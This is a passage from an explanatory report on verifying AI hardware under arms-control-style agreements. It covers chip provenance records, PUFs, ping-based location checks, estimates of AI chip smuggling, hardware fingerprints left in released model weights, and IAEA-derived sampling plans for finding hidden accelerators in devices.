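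Reimann and colleagues conclude that no established formal process exists for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy throughout its supply chain. A design typically passes from its owner to a design house, a foundry, an assembly plant and an equipment maker before it reaches a user, and each handover requires a separate check.

#### Parts lists with origins

A hardware bill of materials lists a device's parts, their quantities and the origin of each part, which may include the manufacturer, factory and production batch. The inspector can compare it with other companies' records. Suppose the maker of the 5,000 controllers lists 5,000 ordinary processors and no accelerators, but a distributor's books show that the maker also bought 5,000 Myriad X chips. The inspector then has a reason to open the controllers, even if they look normal from outside.

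The comparison fails if the maker bought the accelerators through another company or produced them itself. The list also usually itemizes parts only down to the chip package, so it omits an NPU inside a processor unless the agreement requires it to be listed.

#### Identities that are hard to copy

Records are useful only if an inspector can match them to physical chips. According to an investigation by The Information, which Allen cited in written testimony to the US House science committee, smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already smuggled to China and attached the copies to other machines.

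A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip an identity that can't be peeled off like a label. It uses process variation, the small manufacturing differences between chips that also make side-channel comparisons difficult. When certain memory cells power on, each settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors. The resulting pattern is nearly the same each time a given chip powers on and is unrelated to the pattern of any other chip.

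Suppose the factory records the pattern of 256 cells. A later reading of the same chip might differ in about 26 of them, because some cells are almost evenly balanced. A different chip would differ in about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. An inspector who accepts up to 60 differences would recognize the right chip almost every time. A wrong chip would pass only if its number of differences were at least 8.5 standard deviations below average.

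A physical unclonable function (PUF) can confirm only that a chip is the one the factory registered. An accelerator that the factory never registered won't be in the database, but the inspector has to find it before he can check. The inspector also needs to trust the circuit that reports the PUF's pattern, since a chip could be built to report a stored copy of another chip's pattern.

#### Seals and escorts

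Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track sensitive chips. Employees watched the production run, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to do for millions of chips.

A tamper-evident seal reduces the need for escorts because it shows damage if someone opens the crate. An inspector could also seal a controller's case after examining it, so that adding an accelerator later would leave a sign. The seal needs a unique feature, such as a random pattern of particles, or a violator could replace it with a copy. A seal also can't reveal anything the inspector missed before applying it.

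### Checking where chips are

Location verification checks that a chip is still where its owner says it is. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses it as a tool for enforcing US export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) features an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. They judged that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

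In the ping method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own key. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip can't be there. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers this method difficult to fake, though much less precise than GPS. A slow reply is inconclusive, since a busy network could also cause it.

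The method relies on the signing key staying inside the chip. Attackers have extracted attestation keys from some server processors. If they extracted this key, they could copy it to a small computer in Singapore and have that computer answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) points out that pings give little information about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet connected. She suggests using pings as the first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Remote video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI. Avellar also sees export controls as a chance to test methods that international AI agreements may later need.

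The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. They still recommend inspections as a supplement because pings have serious limitations.

Requiring such checks has been politically disputed. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, but had never put this in writing.

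On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the US that specialize in renting out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, the tool had been largely optional. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

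Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A more basic limit for devices such as the controllers is that the method locates only chips that have a key and a network connection, and a hidden accelerator need not respond to a location request.

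### AI chip smuggling as a test

Since 2022, the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The resulting smuggling is the best available test of whether anyone can track these chips after they leave the factory. Estimates of the scale of the smuggling vary widely.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
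| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | More than 450,000 chips |
| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |

The estimates cover different periods and use different units, so they may disagree less than they seem to. They all also depend partly on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and news reports for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If that is half of the smuggling, the total is about 600,000, but if it is only a tenth, the total is about 3 million.

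The 450,000 chips equal about 2.2% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, so a 2% error like the one in the factory example could hide most of them. The factories and Nvidia presumably did count these chips, but the chips could no longer be traced after the first sale. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each transaction is an opportunity to divert it.

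#### Who found the diversions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). Prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes.

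Researchers have found others in public records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, identified three routes:

- Chinese procurement records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.
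- Trade data from Southeast Asia revealed 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Corporate filings showed a complicated ownership structure, with possible ties to China, behind Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the first two routes account for only about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of the estimated total. Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they include only chips named in the available documents. Public records seem more useful for identifying routes than for estimating how many chips travel along them.

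Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal signs of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries can record the value, timing or origin of the same goods differently.

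Investigators can also check whether the reported destination has enough electricity to run the chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

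#### The missing Megaspeed chips

The Megaspeed case shows that chips can be hard to count even for their manufacturer. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

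Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and US authorities are still investigating, as TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* reported in November. If Nvidia's later statement is right, the first audit missed more than a third of one customer's chips. An inspector without Nvidia's sales records would probably miss more.

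Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. An agreement that limited the compute a country uses, rather than the chips it owns, would therefore also have to count chips rented abroad.

The comparison with an agreement isn't exact, because China doesn't help enforce US export controls and its companies have no duty to report the chips to Washington. Under an agreement, both the exporting and importing countries would declare the chips, and inspectors could look for discrepancies like the one in the Malaysian data. But a government that wanted to cheat could falsify its own records.

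### Traces of hardware in released models

Undeclared chips can also leave evidence in what they produce. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, 12 November 2026), Will DePue found that six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence. US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwells, but had published no technical evidence.

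DePue needed only the models' parameters, which the companies had released. Before training begins, software sets a model's parameters to random numbers. It generates them from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the core count as well as the seed. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148 cores, the GB200 and GB300 have 152, and the fastest H100, from the older Hopper generation, has 132.

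Training changes the parameters but doesn't completely erase their starting values. DePue generated possible starting values for different seeds and core counts, and looked for a set that matched what remained in the finished model. Even a faint match can be convincing because a model has so many parameters. If the correlation between two sets of n numbers is r, its strength in standard deviations is approximately

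z = r × √n

With a billion parameters, a correlation of only 0.002 is 63 standard deviations from zero.

A search this large will produce some strong matches by chance. Among about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, DePue expected the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. He also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

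DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. With 24 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. None of those developers was trying to hide anything, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against a developer who was.

#### What the traces can prove

The traces show which kind of chip created the starting values. DePue infers that the same kind of chip was used for training, which is likely but not certain. The only alternative he identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

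The method can't show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, so the companies may have rented them legally in another country. It also can't distinguish an H100 from an H800, a version with slower links between chips that Nvidia once sold legally in China, because they have the same number of cores.

The traces don't show how many chips a company used either, so DePue estimated this from the size of each model and the amount of training data. His best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. At the B200's rating, the best estimate is about 4,500 to 6,800 H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed.

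Under an agreement, an inspector could compare such traces with a developer's declaration. If the developer had declared only Hopper chips but traces in its new model pointed to a chip with 148 cores, the developer would have to explain the difference. The inspector would learn that undeclared hardware probably existed without first finding it.

Now that the method is public, a developer can evade it fairly easily by generating the starting values on a declared chip or an ordinary processor and then training elsewhere. The developer could also keep the model private. The parties could require developers to give inspectors the seed and the finished parameters, but inspectors could still verify only where the starting values were generated.

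#### Traces of later computing

Other traces come from the computation. Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different chips and software split long sums differently, so their results can differ slightly.

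An auditor who repeats a training run on another type of GPU, with the same data order and seed, can end up with different parameters even if the developer was honest. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) treats this as an obstacle to auditing. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes using the same effect as evidence of the hardware used. It reports running models in dozens of setups. In nearly all cases, results were identical when the setup stayed the same and differed consistently when it changed. An inspector could repeat some of a developer's declared work on the declared type of chip and check whether the results matched exactly.

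A mismatch could mean that the work ran on different hardware, or it could come from a software update or a different setting. The inspector would need a full description of the setup to tell these apart. *SeedPrints* reports that biases from a model's random starting values can also identify the seed used to train it. That could help an inspector establish that a supposedly new model descends from an older one, and so avoid counting the same training run twice.

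## How many devices to inspect

An inspector who suspects hidden hardware has to examine devices, because chip records don't include accelerators that no factory registered. There are too many phones, routers and controllers to take apart every one, so the inspector checks a random sample and uses the result to judge how much could be hidden in the rest.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a fraction p of all devices contain a hidden accelerator, and a check recognizes such a device with probability s. Each randomly chosen device then has a chance of ps of exposing the violation, and the chance that n devices all fail to expose it is (1 − ps)ⁿ. To find at least one violating device with confidence C, the inspector needs

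n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps)

devices, rounded up. At 95% confidence this is close to 3/(ps).

| Share of devices that violate | Devices to inspect if the check never misses | Devices to inspect if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample of 299 is as informative about a billion devices as about 100,000. But after 299 clean checks, almost 1% of the devices could still be in violation, which is about 1,000 devices in the smaller population and 10 million in the larger one.

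Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests use the same three inputs. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the confidence level, the level of infestation to detect and the efficacy of the check separately. The efficacy of the check is easy to leave out of a report. The IAEA cautions in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that a plan designed for 90% detection may achieve less, because an inspector can select a falsified item and then fail to identify it.

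For a small shipment, the inspector needs slightly fewer devices because he never checks the same one twice. The IAEA's formula for this case is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of falsified ones and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. It assumes that the check never misses. For the 5,000 industrial controllers at 95% confidence, the inspector would have to check 291 if 50 were altered, 2,254 if 5 were, and 4,750 if only one was. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation never saves more than three items in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards.

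Some inspections can aim for less than a 95% chance of finding a violation. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, which would require inspecting 23, 69 or 230 devices if 1% of a large population were in violation. Five yearly inspections at 50% would have a 97% chance of finding a violation if the accelerators stayed in place and the inspector drew a new sample each time.

### Many small accelerators or a few large ones

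A violator who wants to hide a fixed amount of compute can choose how many devices to spread it across. The table shows three ways to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents among a billion devices, assuming that checks never miss hidden compute and that the chips used are very efficient, performing 10 trillion operations per joule.

| H100-equivalents in each altered device | Altered devices | Share of all devices | Extra power in each | Devices to inspect for 95% confidence |
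|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 million | 1% | 2 watts | 299 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 0.1% | 20 watts | 2,995 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 200 watts | 29,956 |

An accelerator of 0.01 H100-equivalents has a little over half the speed of a modern phone's NPU. A sample of a few hundred devices is enough to include one, but the inspector has to examine each device carefully to recognize it. An accelerator a hundred times as fast would overload a router's power adapter and stand out in an X-ray, so the inspector can use a quick check but has to repeat it on about 30,000 devices.

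If a violator hides a total amount of compute H among N devices, putting h in each device it uses, inspectors must sample roughly 3Nh/(Hs) devices, where s is the probability that a check detects the compute in such a device. The violator therefore wants h/s to be as large as possible, which means adding compute to each of these devices until just before the check becomes likely to detect it.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. A manual by the IAEA (1982) uses the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kilograms are missing. They prepare for three kinds of theft:

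- The thief might empty 75 containers. A quick test would reveal an empty container, and the inspectors would have to test 470.
- If the thief knows that the quick test notices only losses above a fifth, he might take 4 kilograms from each of 375 containers. The inspectors would need a more precise test, but for only 96 containers.
- The thief might take a tiny amount from every container. The inspectors would then make about 40 precise measurements across the whole plant and add up the differences from the plant's records.

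The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the thief picks the best strategy against the inspectors' plan. This gives a sample of 479 containers for the quick test, almost the same as 470.

An inspector could also benefit from adding up small differences across devices. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes this as better than testing items one by one when someone has falsified many of them slightly. Suppose all 5,000 controllers secretly draw 0.2 watts more than they should, while legitimate ones vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 watts. One controller's excess would be half a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from normal variation, but the average of 300 controllers would be 8.7 standard errors too high. This works only if the inspector has a trustworthy figure for what a legitimate controller draws.

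### Dividing the sample among types of device

A solar-farm inverter can hide far more compute than a phone, so the inspector should not give every device the same chance of selection. The IAEA handles this by sorting items into groups and calculating a sample for each:

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

Here x is the most that one item in the group could contribute, and M is the total amount the inspector wants to detect. The example below uses invented device counts and sets M to 100,000 H100-equivalents and β to 5%.

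| Type of device | Number | Most that each could hide (H100-equivalents) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 900 million | 0.01 | 270 |
| Home routers | 100 million | 0.12 | 360 |
| Electric cars | 10 million | 1 | 300 |
| Solar-farm inverters | 1 million | 15 | 450 |

The inspector would examine one inverter in about 2,200 but only one phone in 3.3 million. However a violator divided the 100,000 H100-equivalents among the four groups, the chance of detection would be at least 95% if the checks never missed. In the IAEA's example of a plant with seven groups, three very different ways of dividing the theft each left the thief a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of escape.

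The plan depends on a realistic value for x, the amount of compute one device could hide. IAEA plans usually assume that every item in a group holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this assumption. If some inverters could hide 30 H100-equivalents instead of 15, a violator would use those and need half as many. The inspector should either base x on the model that can hide the most or put that model in its own group.

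Inspectors could also miss a violation by looking at each owner or country separately. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) discusses several owners who each lend a few chips to one secret training run. An inspector auditing one of them would be looking for a very small fraction of that owner's chips. Shavit proposes sampling from all the owners' chips as if they belonged to a single owner.

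### When the sample is not random

The formulas work only if the inspector samples at random from a population that includes the altered devices. Checking devices from shops and warehouses can't reveal altered ones on a military base. If nine tenths of the altered devices were somewhere the inspector never sampled, he would need about ten times as many checks, and if all of them were, he would find none however many devices he checked.

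Devices from the same shipment also tend to be alike. Suppose a port receives a thousand shipments and every device in ten of them is altered. Then 1% of the devices are altered, but an inspector who took his 299 devices from only three shipments would have about a 3% chance of finding one, compared with 95% if he sampled at random from all the devices. He should spread the sample over as many shipments as possible.

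The inspected party must not be able to predict or influence which devices are selected. Inspecting every hundredth device is risky, because a violator who knows the pattern can place altered devices between the chosen ones. It is safer if the inspected party first submits a complete list of serial numbers and the inspector then picks from it at random. The inspector must then confirm that each device received is the one requested, and not an unaltered one with a copied label. The IAEA sometimes inspects two plants at the same time so that they cannot both show inspectors the same nuclear material.

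Refusals can also hide a violation. If 1% of phones were altered, a sample of 299 would contain three of them on average. If 5% of owners refused to hand over their phones, about 15 phones would be missing from the sample, and all the altered ones could be among them. Replacing the missing phones with phones from willing owners would restore the sample's size, but the sample would still not be random.

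### What false alarms do

The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate of its statistical tests at about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 checks of honest devices would produce about 100 false alarms. If each took an engineer two days to investigate, the follow-up would take about 200 working days.

Most alarms will be false when violations are rare. Suppose 0.01% of devices violate, and the check catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of compliant devices. Among 10,000 devices, the inspector would expect about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. If 1% of devices violated, the inspector would expect 99 false alarms and 90 real ones, so an alarm would be nearly as likely to be real as false.

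Under the sampling formula, finding a single violating device is enough to expose the violation. But if the check has a 1% false alarm rate, an inspector who tests 299 compliant devices has a 95% chance of getting at least one alarm. The inspector should therefore follow up an alarm from a quick check with a closer examination before making any accusation.

### A plan in stages

The inspector can save time by giving most devices a quick check and using slower methods only on those that fail it. The times and error rates in the plan below are illustrative assumptions. A large accelerator counts as 1 H100-equivalent and a small one as 0.01.

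| Stage | Hours per device | Catches a large accelerator | Catches a small accelerator | Flags an honest device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power rating, cooling and X-ray | 1/6 | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Opening the case, checking parts and measuring power | 8 | 95% | 60% | 2% |
| Laboratory imaging, destroying the chip if necessary | 80 | 99% | 90% | 0.1% |

The inspector reports a violation only if a device fails all three stages. If errors at the three stages are independent, the chance of recognizing a large accelerator is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85%. Each extra stage makes the inspector more likely to miss a violation but much less likely to make a false accusation.

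If 0.01% of devices contain a large accelerator, the inspector has to start with 35,391 devices to have a 95% chance of finding one. About 357 would go on to the second stage and 10 to the laboratory. The work would take around 9,600 hours. Sending every device straight to the laboratory would require about 30,000 devices but take 2.4 million hours.

This route would never find a small accelerator, because the quick check passes all of them. The inspector therefore needs a second random sample of devices that skip the quick check. With a combined detection rate of 54% for small accelerators, he would need to sample 554 devices to find a violation present in 1% of the population. Opening all 554 and sending about 14 to the laboratory would take about 5,600 hours.

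Together the two routes would take about eight people a year. About 18 honest devices would reach the laboratory, where the assumed error rate gives a 1.8% chance of at least one false accusation. A second laboratory could repeat the analysis before the inspecting party accused anyone.

The violator could respond by choosing an accelerator size between the two. Suppose accelerators of 0.1 H100-equivalents also pass the quick check, but the later stages identify them as reliably as large ones. They would be in 0.1% of devices, and the second route would have only a 41% chance of finding one. Restoring that chance to 95% would require opening about 3,200 devices and would increase the time spent on that route from 5,600 hours to 31,000. Improving the quick check to detect an extra 20 watts would probably take less work.

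Shavit estimated how many data-centre chips inspectors would have to check to detect a secret training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. He assumed a total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to detect because they use fewer chips. To detect a run the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would have to check the equivalent of about a quarter of all the H100s in a stockpile each year.

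His inspectors could check each chip more easily, because they would read a log of the chip's work. They would also have a list of all the chips. Inspectors looking for undeclared accelerators in ordinary devices would have neither the logs nor the list.

### Batches in which only some chips are altered

*SCARF* (2024) describes taking chips apart as practical only for random samples, because it is slow and expensive. If every chip in a batch contains the same accelerator, dismantling one is enough to find it. If only 1% do, dismantling three gives the inspector about a 3% chance of finding one.

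Ashok and colleagues describe how a chip factory could produce such a mixed batch by using a second mask, the patterned plate that prints a layer of the circuit, for some of the chips. In their example, a thief could earn enough from a few altered bank cards in a batch to pay for the extra mask. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a changed mask, because the company's software requires approvals and staff test the chips for anomalies. One dishonest employee would therefore find it difficult to alter a batch, but a government that can order the whole company to cooperate may still be able to.

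Inspectors can also dismantle fewer chips if they know which wafer each one came from. A mask normally prints its pattern across a whole wafer, so altered chips would come from particular wafers. Suppose 100 wafers yielded 130,000 chips and one wafer was altered. An inspector picking chips at random would have to dismantle about 300 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. With reliable records linking each chip to its wafer, the inspector could dismantle one chip from each wafer, 100 in total, and be certain of finding an altered one. This works only if every chip on the altered wafer was altered, which may not be the case, because a mask can carry several copies of a design and the factory could alter just one.

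Mixed batches would also make a faster imaging method suggested by Baker and colleagues less reliable. A laboratory could take many copies of a chip, expose a different layer in each and photograph them all at once, instead of removing one chip's layers one by one. The combined picture would be accurate only if the copies were identical. With 12 copies from a batch in which 1% were altered, there is an 11% chance that at least one would be an altered chip, and each altered chip would show the change in one layer at most.

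*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) calculates how many chips a buyer of 100,000 would have to destroy in testing for a 99% chance of finding an altered one. If 50 were altered, the buyer would have to destroy more than 8% of the 100,000. If only one was altered, the buyer would have to destroy 99%, leaving 1,000 chips to use.

One altered chip adds too little compute to matter much if the concern is hidden training capacity. It could matter a great deal in a drone with a forbidden ability, or in a device that monitors compliance with the agreement. In those cases the inspector has to check every unit without destroying it, which he could do with batch fingerprints like those of Agrawal and colleagues. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* argues for external electrical tests that need only access to a chip's pins, which would suit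 this screening.

If the inspector checks every unit, the chance of finding the altered unit equals the test's detection rate. A power measurement would therefore be very likely to find one controller with a running Myriad X among the 5,000, but not one whose Myriad X was switched off.

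## What access inspectors could get

A random sample is useful only if owners hand over the devices and let inspectors examine them properly. Most examinations also reveal things the inspector doesn't need to know. A teardown shows how the maker saved money, and firmware may contain the program that runs a factory. A rival with a chip's netlist could copy years of design work or look for weaknesses to attack. Even the rating of a missile's power supply could help an enemy.

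Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when the information is very sensitive and when the method reveals much more than whether the inspected party complied. It disappears if satellites and spies have already shown the other side everything an inspector would see. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he worried they would learn about the security services that protected him. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

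### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two properties of a technology to explain when states agree on arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

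An agreement must give inspectors enough access to catch cheating, but no more than both sides will tolerate. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, states tolerate less access, because an inspector who comes to see one thing also sees many others. There may then be no level of access that is both sufficient and tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of conditions the "dead zone".

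Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because few other activities depend on it. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear programme, and West Germany eventually accepted inspections.

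Anti-satellite weapons fell into the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk".

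Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 technologies. They coded 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. Only five of the 29 episodes are in the dead zone, and states seriously considered limits in just four of those. The fifth is motor vehicles, which nobody seems to have tried to ban. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen into the dead zone, but acknowledge that states had little reason to limit them.

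#### Data-centre chips, industrial machines and consumer goods

The theory can still help inspectors looking for AI hardware, although they need to distinguish declared from undeclared compute rather than civilian from military use. H100-class chips are easy to recognize, so inspectors need fairly little access to check a rule about how many a country owns. They need much more access to check a rule about what the chips compute, and the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

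An accelerator inside an industrial controller is much harder to see. The same model of controller may run a brewery or an ammunition plant, and the owner of an ammunition plant may object to measurements on site. But controllers are portable, so the inspector can take units from a shipment before anyone installs them, or ask the owner to replace one and examine the old unit elsewhere. Both options remove much of the risk of taking measurements near other sensitive equipment.

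Phones and routers are in one respect the easiest devices to inspect, although under the theory they should be the hardest because they are even more widespread. Anyone can buy a phone and take it apart, and competitors do, so a teardown reveals no secret that the manufacturer could have expected to keep. Inspectors would find it harder to get design files, signing keys and owners' private data, which don't come with a purchased device.

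#### How the argument applies to AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and states won't reveal their algorithms. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead, although others could then respond only after the damage is done.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, also doubts that arms control suits AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, with states competing over inputs such as compute and energy, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a class of weapons to count and limit. This argument is stronger against counting AI systems than against counting chips, because chips are an input, like the nuclear material that nuclear inspectors count. But the concern is fair for ordinary devices, since almost all of them contain some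 compute.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about verifying large training runs. He places computing power between missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large clusters are conspicuous and depend on a few suppliers. Vaynman and Volpe write mainly about algorithms and military applications, so the two arguments could both be right. Neither offers much hope of finding small accelerators in devices, because these accelerators have none of the features that make large clusters conspicuous.

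Daley mainly warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose a manufacturer allows only infrared photographs of its controllers' chips. Critics in the inspecting country point out that a small or disguised accelerator could escape notice, and they demand sharper images. The manufacturer resists because sharper images would expose the circuits. Better image-analysis software would help the inspector, but it could also extract more secrets from pictures he already has, which gives the manufacturer a reason to offer less access.

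How much remaining doubt a government accepts is therefore partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Only underground tests required these inspections, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

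### What inspectors found, missed and were refused

#### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared facilities they checked, mainly two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos, who led the agency's inspection team in Iraq, later said they had never been to the new research area, where Iraq did most of its secret development work. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, quotes him expressing surprise at the size of the place.

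After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq at first declared only the nuclear material it had already reported. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors traced undeclared uranium-enrichment equipment to military camps, where Iraqi personnel repeatedly refused them entry. While some inspectors waited at a front gate, a convoy tried to leave by the back. Inspectors photographed it, and the Iraqis fired warning shots. The equipment was too large to hide on the road, but a few people could carry a rack of H100s out by hand.

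The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It has argued that it would have prevented most of the hidden work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings if it had had that access in 1991. This is plausible for buildings on a site the inspectors already visited, but less so for a military camp they had no reason to suspect.

South Africa voluntarily declared in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Inspectors still had to work through old production records to check that it had not built more.

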